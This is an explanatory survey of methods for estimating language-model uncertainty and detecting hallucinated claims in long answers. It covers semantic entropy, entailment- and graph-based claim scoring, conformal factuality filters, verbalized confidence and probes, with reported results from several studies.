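The test used short biographies by GPT-4, averaging 442 characters, of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, and the researchers judged 45 of them false. Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than either of two baselines. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other, a version of P(True), gave GPT-4 the sampled answers, asked ten times whether the original claim was true and counted how often it answered yes.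 When the 20% of claims that each method rated most doubtful were removed, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True) than with semantic entropy.

These results are encouraging, but the test was small. With 45 false claims, an AUROC of about 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, and claims from the same biography are not independent. The researchers also could not include a token score, because GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time. The experiment shows that semantic entropy can work on claims from longer text, but not how it compares with token scores there. Bakman and colleagues' later tests also generally favoured asking a new question about each claim.

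Farquhar and colleagues say that writing good questions is the hardest step and the main source of errors. A question can miss the important part of a claim, or it can be too open. If a biography correctly says an actress appeared in a certain film, the question "Which film did she appear in?" has many right answers, so the true claim gets a high uncertainty score.

Including the earlier text in the prompt can also hide errors. Once the biography says that the chemist studied at the Sorbonne, the model will probably answer "Paris" every time it is asked for the city. The false city then has entropy near zero for the same reason that its tokens have low surprisal. Chakrabarti avoided this by comparing each claim with fresh answers to the original prompt, but semantic entropy still fell for later false claims.

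### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Semantic entropy is suited to what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are false claims that change for no good reason when the model answers the same question again. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may sometimes name the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai were also confabulations. The score is most likely to track truth on arbitrary facts that the model has not learned, such as dates and names.

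If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the score is zero, the same as for a fact it has learned perfectly. This is likely for common misconceptions, such as the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar acknowledged, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The AUROC of 0.790 already reflects such mistakes because the test counted every wrong answer. The researchers infer that confabulations made up a large part of their models' errors.

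How common repeated errors are depends on the model and the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD. It proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) found much higher figures, but it counted answers with the same meaning rather than identical ones. All the samples were grouped as having the same meaning for 39% of the wrong answers on AmbigQA and for 99% on questions about invented financial texts. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 over seven datasets.

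Token probabilities sometimes help in these cases. Pawar and colleagues computed a score that combines the average token entropy of the sampled answers with how much their average log-probability varied across samples. Among questions whose answers formed a single group, the median score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of these wrong answers scored below the median for right answers, so the model was both consistent and confident on them.

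### Semantic Energy

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) try to detect repeated errors with logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible token before converting them into probabilities. This conversion, called softmax, keeps only the differences between logits. With only two possible tokens, logits of 12 and 10 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 4 and 2. Ma and colleagues argue that the lost information matters because high logits can indicate that the model had plenty of training on similar text.

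The program samples and groups answers as before, then computes:

energy = −(sum of the average logits of the answers in the group) / (number of answers sampled)

Lower energy means the model is more certain. If all five sampled answers to each of two questions fall into one group, semantic entropy is 0 for both questions. But if the average logit is 20 for the first question and 15 for the second, the energies are −20 and −15, so the second answer looks more doubtful. Agreement still affects the energy. If only three of the five answers to the first question were in the group, its energy would be −12.

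The researchers tested the method on short factual questions in Chinese (Chinese SimpleQA) and English (TriviaQA). The last two columns cover only questions whose sampled answers all fell into one group. Semantic entropy is the same for all of these questions, so its AUROC on them is always 0.50.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Semantic Energy, AUROC | One group: share wrong | One group: Semantic Energy, AUROC |
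|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.72 | 0.76 | 44% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 0.70 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.62 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese | 0.77 | 0.80 | 23% | 0.59 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, English | 0.75 | 0.81 | 14% | 0.66 |

Semantic Energy was better in all four cases, but it still missed many repeated errors. The main comparison also doesn't show that the extra information in logits is responsible for the improvement. Any score that carries some information will beat 0.50 on the single-group questions, and Pawar and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary token probabilities often would.

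Ma and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the theory. The usual training objective depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't directly control the overall size of the logits. Logits resemble a measure of certainty only because of indirect influences, such as how training starts and the limits it places on the model's parameters. Many commercial APIs return log-probabilities but not logits, which limits where the method can be used.

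### Mistakes in grouping

Semantic entropy depends on how accurately the program groups answers by meaning. If ten answers agree but the program wrongly separates one of them, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. In a real example from Farquhar and colleagues, LLaMA 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in different groups and marked a correct answer as a probable confabulation.

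The opposite mistake is to group answers that mean different things, which hides disagreement. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford group behind the method, describes a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. The program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although only the first is right. The looser rule for biographies makes such mistakes easier to make. If the first answer is "in Europe", for example, "the Sorbonne" and "Uppsala" could both be grouped with it because each implies it.

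*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings of answers by meaning with a human's. Groupings made with a large language model, a smaller entailment model or text embeddings matched the human's on roughly 80% to 90% of answer pairs. Kuhn and colleagues had found higher accuracy for their entailment model on very short answers, at 92.7% on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

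Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which probably explains part of their weak results. Two sentences that differ in one digit have very similar embeddings, so the program may put them in one group even though they state different amounts. When the researchers used the similarities directly instead of forming groups, the AUROC for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.49 to 0.75 on the financial texts and from 0.50 to 0.77 on reading handwritten cheques. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, using the similarities directly gave an AUROC of only 0.47 on the financial texts.

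Nguyen and colleagues also replace groups with degrees of similarity. In their score, "1998" and "1 October 1998" can count as close without being the same. The score did better than semantic entropy on short questions, one-sentence summaries and translations, but they did not test it on longer texts.

### The cost of sampling

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computation as answering the question once. The procedure for biographies takes more, because it generates three answers to each of six questions, or 18 new answers per claim. A biography with 26 to 41 claims, the range of averages in FActScore, would need about 470 to 740 new answers.

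Sampling fewer answers takes less compute but makes the estimate crude. With two samples, the discrete version of the estimate can only be 0 if the answers agree or 0.69 if they don't. Two matching answers are weak evidence that the model would always give the same one.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses Bayesian statistics to account for this. The method averages the entropy over every way the model's probability could be spread across the possible meanings, giving more weight to those that fit the samples. Suppose there are two possible meanings and every split of probability between them is equally plausible at first. After two matching answers, the expected entropy is 0.46, and after ten it is 0.25. The discrete version gives 0 in both cases.

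The program also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers. If the model gave the exact answer "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the meaning "Paris" must have a probability of at least 0.9, since other wordings can only add to it, so even one sample can be informative. The number of possible meanings is usually unknown, so the program estimates it from 200 other prompts. It can also keep sampling until its estimate is precise enough, which gives harder questions more samples.

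Ciosek and colleagues tested the method with three models on four of the datasets that Farquhar and colleagues had used. These are the average AUROCs over the 12 combinations:

| Score | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Summed surprisal, a token score computed from one answer, averaged 0.64 on the same questions, so comparing meanings was clearly better here, even with the simpler method. The advantage was sometimes small, though. With five samples from Mistral Small, the newest model, the discrete version had an AUROC of 0.69 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.67 for summed surprisal.

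The Bayesian method helps most when samples are few. Part of its gain probably comes from the token probabilities, which can distinguish between questions whose sampled answers all agree. When the number of samples was adapted to each question, it matched the AUROC of the earlier method with 59% as many samples, or about six instead of ten. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal state, which removes the need to sample.

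## How are the claims of a long answer scored and combined?

Farquhar and colleagues check a biography by asking the model new questions about each claim. A simpler method is to have the model write the whole biography several more times and count how many of the new versions support the claim. Manakul, Liusie and Gales started this line of work in 2023 with SelfCheckGPT, which scores each sentence by how strongly the other versions contradict it on average (*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, 2026). SelfCheckGPT needs only text, so it also works for models that don't provide token probabilities.

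Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, break such methods down into three steps:

1. Split the answer into sentences or claims.
2. Score each one by how consistent it is with other text from the same model.
3. Combine the scores into one number for the whole answer.

A reader who wants to know which facts to check needs only the scores of the individual claims. Combining those scores helps the reader decide whether to trust the answer at all.

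### One claim and five samples

Suppose the biography of the invented chemist, who studied in Uppsala, contains the claim "She studied at the Sorbonne". The model writes five more biographies. All five say that she was a chemist, and samples 1 and 2 add that she was born in Sweden. An entailment model then compares each sample with the claim and gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Sample | University it names | Entails the claim | Contradicts it | Neutral |
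|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the Sorbonne | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 2 | Uppsala | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 3 | none | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Göttingen | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 5 | none | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The simplest score is the average probability of entailment, which is 0.21 here and is roughly the share of samples that support the claim. Averaging the probability that a sample does not contradict the claim gives 0.63. LUQ, a method from 2024, leaves out the neutral probability and averages entailment / (entailment + contradiction), which gives 0.51. LUQ scores sentences, and its variant LUQ-Atomic does the same for claims.

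These scores differ mainly in how they treat samples that don't address the claim. Average entailment counts such samples against the claim, while non-contradiction counts them in its favour. In LUQ, samples 3 and 5 each contribute 0.75, which depends entirely on two tiny probabilities, 0.03 and 0.01. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) avoids this problem by using fixed values. A sample counts as 0 if it supports the claim, 0.5 if it doesn't address it and 1 if it contradicts it. The confidence is one minus the average, or 0.40 here.

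Bouchard and colleagues found that average entailment beat both non-contradiction and LUQ's ratio in every comparison they made on claims. This suggests that it is informative when a sampled answer doesn't mention a claim, even though a short biography leaves out many true facts. Plausibly, this is because models tend to repeat the facts they have learned best and seldom invent the same detail twice. But average entailment gives a true fact a low score if the model mentions it only occasionally, so the score is still affected by how much freedom the model has in what to cover.

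Entailment models also become less reliable on long texts. LUQ-Pair, another variant, compares each sentence of the original answer only with the most similar sentence in each sample:

score = average over samples of (highest consistency with any sentence in the sample)

Samples 3 and 5 have no sentence about her studies. Their best match might be "She was a chemist", which doesn't entail the claim.

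Jiang and colleagues proposed a more elaborate score in 2024. Their program collects the distinct claims from all the samples and draws a line between each claim and every sample that supports it. Counting the lines at a claim gives the share of supporting samples again. Other measures also use the claim's position in the graph. One is closeness centrality, which adds up the number of steps from the claim to every other claim and sample:

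closeness = smallest possible total distance / actual total distance

The example has five claims: her profession, her birthplace and the three universities. The Sorbonne claim is one step from sample 1 and two steps from the profession and the birthplace, which sample 1 also contains. It is three steps from each of the other four samples, and four steps from Uppsala and from Göttingen. These distances add up to 25. The smallest possible total is 13, so the closeness is 13/25, or 0.52. Göttingen also has one supporting sample, but its closeness is only 0.48 because that sample, sample 4, doesn't contain the claim about Sweden. Support counts for more if it comes from a sample that agrees with the others on other points. But Uppsala, the correct answer, has the same closeness as the Sorbonne, so these scores can't show which university is right.

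Bouchard and colleagues also tested scores based on questions, adapting the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues. The adapted score measures how well the new answers agree with one another but, unlike the original procedure, does not compare them with the claim itself. So if the model answers "Uppsala" every time, the false claim about the Sorbonne gets a perfect score.

### Which scores find false claims

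Bouchard and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick. Each model wrote 500 biographies and 400 descriptions of chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, plus ten more sampled answers to each prompt. Gemini-2.5-Flash split the answers into claims, left out subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. For each type of score, the table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models, using the variant that worked best for each model.

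| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment of the claim by the samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Position in the claim graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Questions about the claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Best score for whole sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

Simple entailment was never more than 0.01 behind the best score for claims, and it had the highest precision-recall area in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The graph's tiny lead on biographies may be luck, since Bouchard and colleagues had five graph measures to pick the best from but only three entailment measures.

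Simple entailment also needs far fewer extra runs of a language model. With ten samples and an answer of 25 claims, a typical number in the study, it needs 11: ten to write the samples and one to split the answer. The graph needs about 31, because the program must also split every sample and merge the claims, and the questions need about 176. Five samples did nearly as well as ten, which would reduce simple entailment to six runs.

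Sentences are harder to classify than claims. Between 35% and 58% of the sentences were correct, compared with 65% to 79% of the claims, because one false detail makes a whole sentence wrong. A sentence with four true facts and one false one counts as wrong, but it may still look consistent with most of the samples.

The poor results for questions are more surprising. Bouchard and colleagues explain them using the example claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Ryan is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer, so the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers. If the model gives a different one each time, the true claim looks doubtful. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one answer but reveals it. A question about the whole sentence, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", has a single complete answer. Consistent with this explanation,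 questions about sentences had a higher AUROC than questions about claims in seven of the ten combinations, although sentences are generally harder to classify. Farquhar and colleagues also used larger units than Bouchard and colleagues, which may help explain their better results. Leaving the original claim out of the comparison probably also worsened the results for questions.

Bouchard and colleagues did not compute token scores for individual claims, but *IUQ* compares both kinds of score on the same claims. It had models answer prompts about 50 people and 50 LongFact topics, with five answers per prompt. These are the average AUROCs for the five open models in the study:

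| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Share of samples that support the claim | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Closeness in the claim graph | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| *IUQ* | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Counting supporting samples beat every token score by about 0.2 in both tests. Both kinds of score were tested against the same labels, so this is the clearest evidence so far that bad labels and impossible questions aren't the only reasons token scores do poorly on long answers. However, both studies appear to pool claims from all the answers, so part of the lead may come from recognising obscure people.

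### Asking without the surrounding text

Counting support fails when all the samples repeat the same mistake. *IUQ* gives the example of a model that gets a person's profession wrong and makes up a whole biography to match. The samples agree with one another, but the model gives inconsistent answers when asked only about the profession. *IUQ* therefore adds questions to the count of supporting samples:

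1. The model writes up to three questions about each claim.
2. It answers each question three times in a new session, without seeing the biography.
3. It estimates what percentage of the answers contradict the claim or anything before it in the biography.
4. The program adds part of this contradiction to the scores of later claims, with less for claims further away.

Because the new session leaves out the biography, an earlier mistake can't steer the answers, as it can in the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues. Passing on the contradiction also covers claims that depend on an earlier mistake. The weight of claim i is:

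W(i) = Σ (contradiction of claim j) × e^(−λ(i − j)), summed over all claims j up to i

If 80% of the answers contradict the claim about the university, none contradict the next two claims, and λ is 1, the three weights are 0.80, 0.29 and 0.11. Some of the doubt about the Sorbonne would therefore carry over to a claim about the city.

As printed, the final formula multiplies this weight by the share of samples that support the claim. A claim that no sample supports would then get zero uncertainty, so the code that produced the results presumably combines the two differently.

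Most of the improvement came from the questions. The average AUROC on biographies over four models was 0.825 when the score was the share of supporting samples, 0.849 with the questions, and 0.856 when contradictions also affected later claims. The questions may work better here than in the study by Bouchard and colleagues because *IUQ* checks whether the answers contradict the biography. For example, "comedian" and "actress" are different answers, but neither contradicts the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor.

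*IUQ* also scored each claim by the average token entropy of the short answers to its questions. For the five open models, this gave an AUROC of 0.72 on biographies and 0.60 on LongFact, compared with 0.64 and 0.54 for the highest token entropy in the original text. Qwen2 improved most, from 0.64 to 0.84 on biographies, but Llama 3.3 fell from 0.67 to 0.63. Taking a claim out of the long answer therefore recovers some of the signal in token probabilities, though counting support still works much better.

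All this takes a lot of computation. For 9,035 claims by GPT-4o, *IUQ* generated 61,161 short answers, or nearly seven per claim. It used about 47% more tokens than the graph method.

### Scoring the whole answer

The usual way to score a whole answer is to average the scores of its claims. Bouchard and colleagues compared this with scores computed directly from whole biographies. The table gives each score's correlation with the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

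| Score | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entailment of the claims | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Length-normalised token probability | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.47 | not available |
| Semantic entropy, sign reversed | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Similarity of whole texts (BERTScore) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

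Token probability did reasonably well for the two GPT models but carried almost no information for the Gemini models. By default, the Gemini models reason before they answer, which might explain the difference. In SALT, reasoning made token probabilities worse at finding errors. But the two families differ in many other ways, and the study did not test this explanation.

BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using embeddings, came within 0.01 of claim-by-claim scoring for both GPT models. A rough comparison of whole biographies may be enough to recognise a person the model has learned little about, but it can't show which claims to check. On science and geography, whole-answer scores were weaker, and the best correlation for each model was between 0.37 and 0.62.

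Using the lowest claim score instead of the average reduced the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17. This is expected when the aim is to predict the share of correct claims. An answer with nine claims at a confidence of 0.9 and one at 0.1 has an average of 0.82 and a minimum of 0.1. An answer with ten claims at 0.5 has a higher minimum but probably contains many more errors. The minimum is more useful to someone who can't accept a single false claim, such as a doctor checking a list of drug interactions.

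Luo and colleagues try to improve both the scoring and the combining in AGSC. Their program starts with whole sentences and splits only some of them into claims:

- If the samples mostly support or mostly contradict a sentence, the program scores the sentence as a whole.
- If most of the probability is neutral, but the averages for entailment and contradiction differ by more than 0.1, it splits the sentence and scores each claim.
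- If most of the probability is neutral and the two averages are nearly equal, it skips the sentence as irrelevant.

AGSC took about 60% less time than LUQ-Atomic, which splits every sentence. For GPT-4.1-mini's biographies, the correlation between uncertainty and the share of supported claims was −0.71 with AGSC, compared with −0.57 with LUQ-Atomic and −0.51 with AGSC without selective splitting. The advantage was smaller elsewhere. For Llama3-70B's biographies, the correlation was −0.34, compared with −0.32 for LUQ, and on LongFact, AGSC was about level with the best earlier method for two of the three models. Luo and colleagues also found that more detailed prompts, which specify topics such as birth and education, generally improved the correlations, presumably because they left less choice of topic.

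AGSC also groups the sentences and claims by topic, averages the uncertainty within each topic, and weights each topic by its share of the answer. This is meant to reduce the influence of minor topics, but the printed formula gives the same result as a plain average. Suppose eight claims about a career each have an uncertainty of 0.2 and two about family each have 0.7. The weighted average of the topics is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, which is also the plain average of the ten claims. The two averages also match when a claim belongs partly to several topics. Yet Luo and colleagues report that removing this step weakened the correlation for GPT-4.1-mini on LongFact from −0.37 to −0.20, so the program must differ from the formula.

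### Removing doubtful claims

Claim scores can also be used to edit an answer. A program deletes the claims with low confidence, and a language model rewrites the rest as continuous text. Jiang and colleagues call this uncertainty-aware decoding. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less certain half of the claims from Gemini-2.5-Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90.

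The filter removes many true claims along with the false ones. Out of 100 claims, 72 were correct before filtering. Filtering left 50, of which about 45 were correct, so it removed about 23 of the 28 false claims and about 27 of the 72 true ones. Bouchard and colleagues also warn that the edited text looks more certain than the original, so readers may trust the remaining errors more. Marking doubtful claims instead of deleting them would avoid this problem and keep the true claims.

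A high share of correct claims is therefore a poor goal by itself, because a model can reach it by saying very little. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, when they reproduced five methods for training models to be more factual. On biographies, FAITH had the highest precision of these methods, at 0.374 compared with 0.351 for the untrained model. But its answers contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. Recall, measured as the number of supported claims divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1, was 0.019 for FAITH and 0.472 for the untrained model.

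Declining to answer can have a similar effect on short questions. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the untrained model answered 188 and got 34 right, or 18% of those it attempted. The model trained with another method, FLAME, answered 149 and got 32 right, so its accuracy on attempted questions was higher, at 21%, although it gave fewer correct answers.

How empty answers are scored can matter even more. Amatya and colleagues gave answers without claims a precision of zero. When they left these answers out, FAITH's precision on a set of general instructions rose from 0.101 to 0.781.

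Models can also raise their precision by adding true but irrelevant claims. Excluding these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general instructions, for all the methods that wrote long answers. The choice of source had a larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points. The article supported only two fifths of the claims supported by the web search. A filter tuned on Wikipedia labels may therefore delete many true claims because Wikipedia lacks them.

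### Filtering with a guarantee

A user who filters an answer has to decide how strict to be. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the threshold so that all the remaining claims in an answer are correct with at least a given probability, such as 80%. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets thresholds from checked examples:

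1. Collect answers to n prompts and check every claim in them.
2. For each answer, record the confidence of the false claim with the highest confidence. A filter that keeps only claims above this value removes every error in the answer.
3. Sort the n values from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of failures the user accepts.
4. In new answers, keep only the claims with a confidence above this value.

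Suppose the recorded values for nine answers are 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, and the user accepts failure in 20% of cases. The threshold is the value in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70. If a new prompt comes from the same source as the others, the confidence of the highest-confidence false claim in its answer is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all ten answers. In eight cases out of ten it is no higher than 0.70, and the filter removes all the errors.

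The proof holds for any confidence score, but a useless score leads to a very high threshold, so the filter deletes almost every claim. With GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of answers without errors from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on search questions and from 75% to 95% on maths problems. They report that the filtered answers kept most of the original claims.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the checked prompts and the new ones could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. It can fail if the new questions are harder or come from a different field, or if a different model writes the answers. The guarantee also holds only on average, so an overall rate of 80% could consist of 90% for one half of the people and 70% for the other. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, found that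 the guarantee held for biographies as a whole but failed within groups defined by attributes such as sex. One of their methods finds the group with the largest error, sets a separate threshold for it, and repeats. Such methods improved the results within groups and kept the overall guarantee.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* They gave the models a reference text for each question, and in most tests the program that scored the claims had the text too. When they set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to a smaller model, the share of answers without errors could fall below the target, especially on maths problems. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the checked examples brought the share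 back up to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct under the guarantee. Chen and colleagues found that filters often met high targets by producing empty answers, even though the reference text contained the information needed. Larger language models were not reliably better at scoring the claims. Small entailment models did as well or better with less than a hundredth of the computation.

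In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) keep or reject whole answers instead of deleting claims. Their program samples 20 answers to a prompt, multiplies the confidences of the claims in each, and rejects answers whose product is below a threshold set from checked examples. It then picks one of the remaining answers at random or, with some probability, declines to answer. If no answers remain, it always declines.

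The new method and Mohri and Hashimoto's both met their targets on biographies by Llama-3.3-70B. When the new method answered, it kept substantially more claims, and at high targets a language model judge rated its answers as more complete and helpful. But it declined to answer more often, and when these refusals counted as answers, the judge preferred Mohri and Hashimoto's filtered biographies on average. On maths problems, where a solution with missing steps is of little use, the new method gave complete solutions more often at high targets.

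The biographies it gave were slightly more likely to contain an error than those from the filter. This is compatible with the guarantee because refusals count as correct. If a program declines half the prompts and 60% of its answers to the rest contain no errors, it meets a target of 80%.

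## Do a model's internal states or stated confidence tell more?

Comparing a biography with ten others takes a lot of computation. Asking the model how likely a claim is to be true takes less, and so does reading the numbers it computes internally before it writes each token.

### Asking the model

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions and then judge whether their own answers were true. They used the probability a model gave to "True", called P(True), as its confidence in the answer. This avoids the problem of synonyms, because the judgment is a single token whether the answer was "physician" or "doctor".

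The largest model tested in "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" had 52 billion parameters and was only pretrained. Its P(True), the probability it gave that its own answer was true, was well calibrated on trivia, arithmetic, maths and code when the prompt contained solved examples, but less so without them. The examples mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate true answers from false ones. Showing the model several of its own sampled answers before it judged one also helped.

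A model can also write out how confident it is, which requires no access to token probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has models choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" for 0–10% to "Almost certain" for 90–100%.

Asking a model whether its own statements are true works much worse for long answers than for trivia. Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether a sentence from their own answer contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. They used only sentences whose labelled details were all true or all false, which should have made the task easier. Training the models to answer this question helped only slightly.

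Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, compared P(True) with agreement among sampled answers. These are the AUROCs for two small models:

| Signal | Trivia, Qwen3-8B | Trivia, Gemma-3-4B | Biographies, Qwen3-8B | Biographies, Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
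| Corrected P(True) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agreement and corrected P(True) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

On trivia, P(True) was about as good as agreement, but it was clearly worse on claims from biographies. One reason may be that models tend to accept a claim they have little information about simply because it is in the prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model that has learned nothing about a man named Kang Ji-hwan. The model might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

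One correction has the model judge a claim and several alternatives separately. If their confidences total more than 1, the claim's original confidence is divided by that total. With two birth years at 60% each, the corrected confidence is 0.60 / 1.20, or 50%. A third year at 60% would lower it to 33%. An entailment model reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the claim.

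The correction helped, but on biographies it still did worse than agreement among samples. Combining the two improved calibration for biographies but hardly changed the AUROC. The correction also can't help if the model confidently accepts one wrong year and rejects all the others, because its total confidence across the years is then about 1.

### Training models to express doubt

A model could also mark the doubtful claims as it writes. To test this in *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote about 4,000 prompts that name the facts to cover, such as a film's director, release date and awards, which left the models little choice of topic. They also told the models in the prompt to express any uncertainty. Separately, they asked a short question about each fact five times, and counted the fact as unknown to the model if all five answers were wrong.

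The ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, expressed doubt about at most 6% of the unknown facts in their long answers. They did no better on short questions. Newer models may be more cautious, as GPT-5-mini was on SimpleQA.

Training on long answers that express doubt raised the share of facts unknown to Llama-3-8B that it marked as uncertain from 1% to 41%. But the share of known facts it stated correctly fell from 82% to 58%. The share of all facts it handled properly barely changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%. This measure is rather strict, because a fact counts as known if even one of the model's five short answers was right, so expressing doubt about a fact the model got wrong four times out of five counts as a mistake.

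Training on short answers transferred poorly to long ones. The model trained on short answers marked only 13% of unknown facts in long answers, whereas the model trained on long answers marked 71% of unknown facts in short ones.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to attach a number to each claim. Their method, CURE, has four steps:

1. The model learns from examples to reason about a question and then list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A program checks the claims in the examples against retrieved evidence, and a larger model corrects the confidences.
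2. Reinforcement learning rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning.
3. The model is trained on pairs of outputs that contain the same claims with different confidences. Training favours the output whose confidences fit the evidence better.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards correct claims, but the reward applies only to the tokens of the claims and not to the confidences.

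In the last step, a correct claim earns 0.4 points and an incorrect one loses 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct.

Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together, but about 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9. As the model makes fewer errors, it can earn nearly the full reward by being confident about everything. Reinforcement learning also compares whole answers that make different claims, so differences in accuracy outweigh differences in calibration. The pairs in step 3 avoid this by keeping the claims the same.

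The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The untrained model's confidences come from its token probabilities.

| Test | Correct claims, before | Correct claims, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| LongFact | 74.5% | 90.2% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Biographies | 45.7% | 65.9% | 0.69 | 0.68 |

CURE made the answers much more accurate, but the trained model's stated confidences are only moderately good at identifying the remaining errors. On biographies, they did no better than the untrained model's token probabilities. The two AUROCs were computed on different claims, though, and the errors that remain after training may be harder to detect. Counting how many sampled answers support a claim had higher AUROCs in *IUQ*, which tested other models and claims, but unlike CURE, it requires generating several extra answers.

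### Reading the internal state

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 and a constant b of −0.5. The total is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73. Training on labelled examples sets the weights. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation because the model produces the hidden states anyway.

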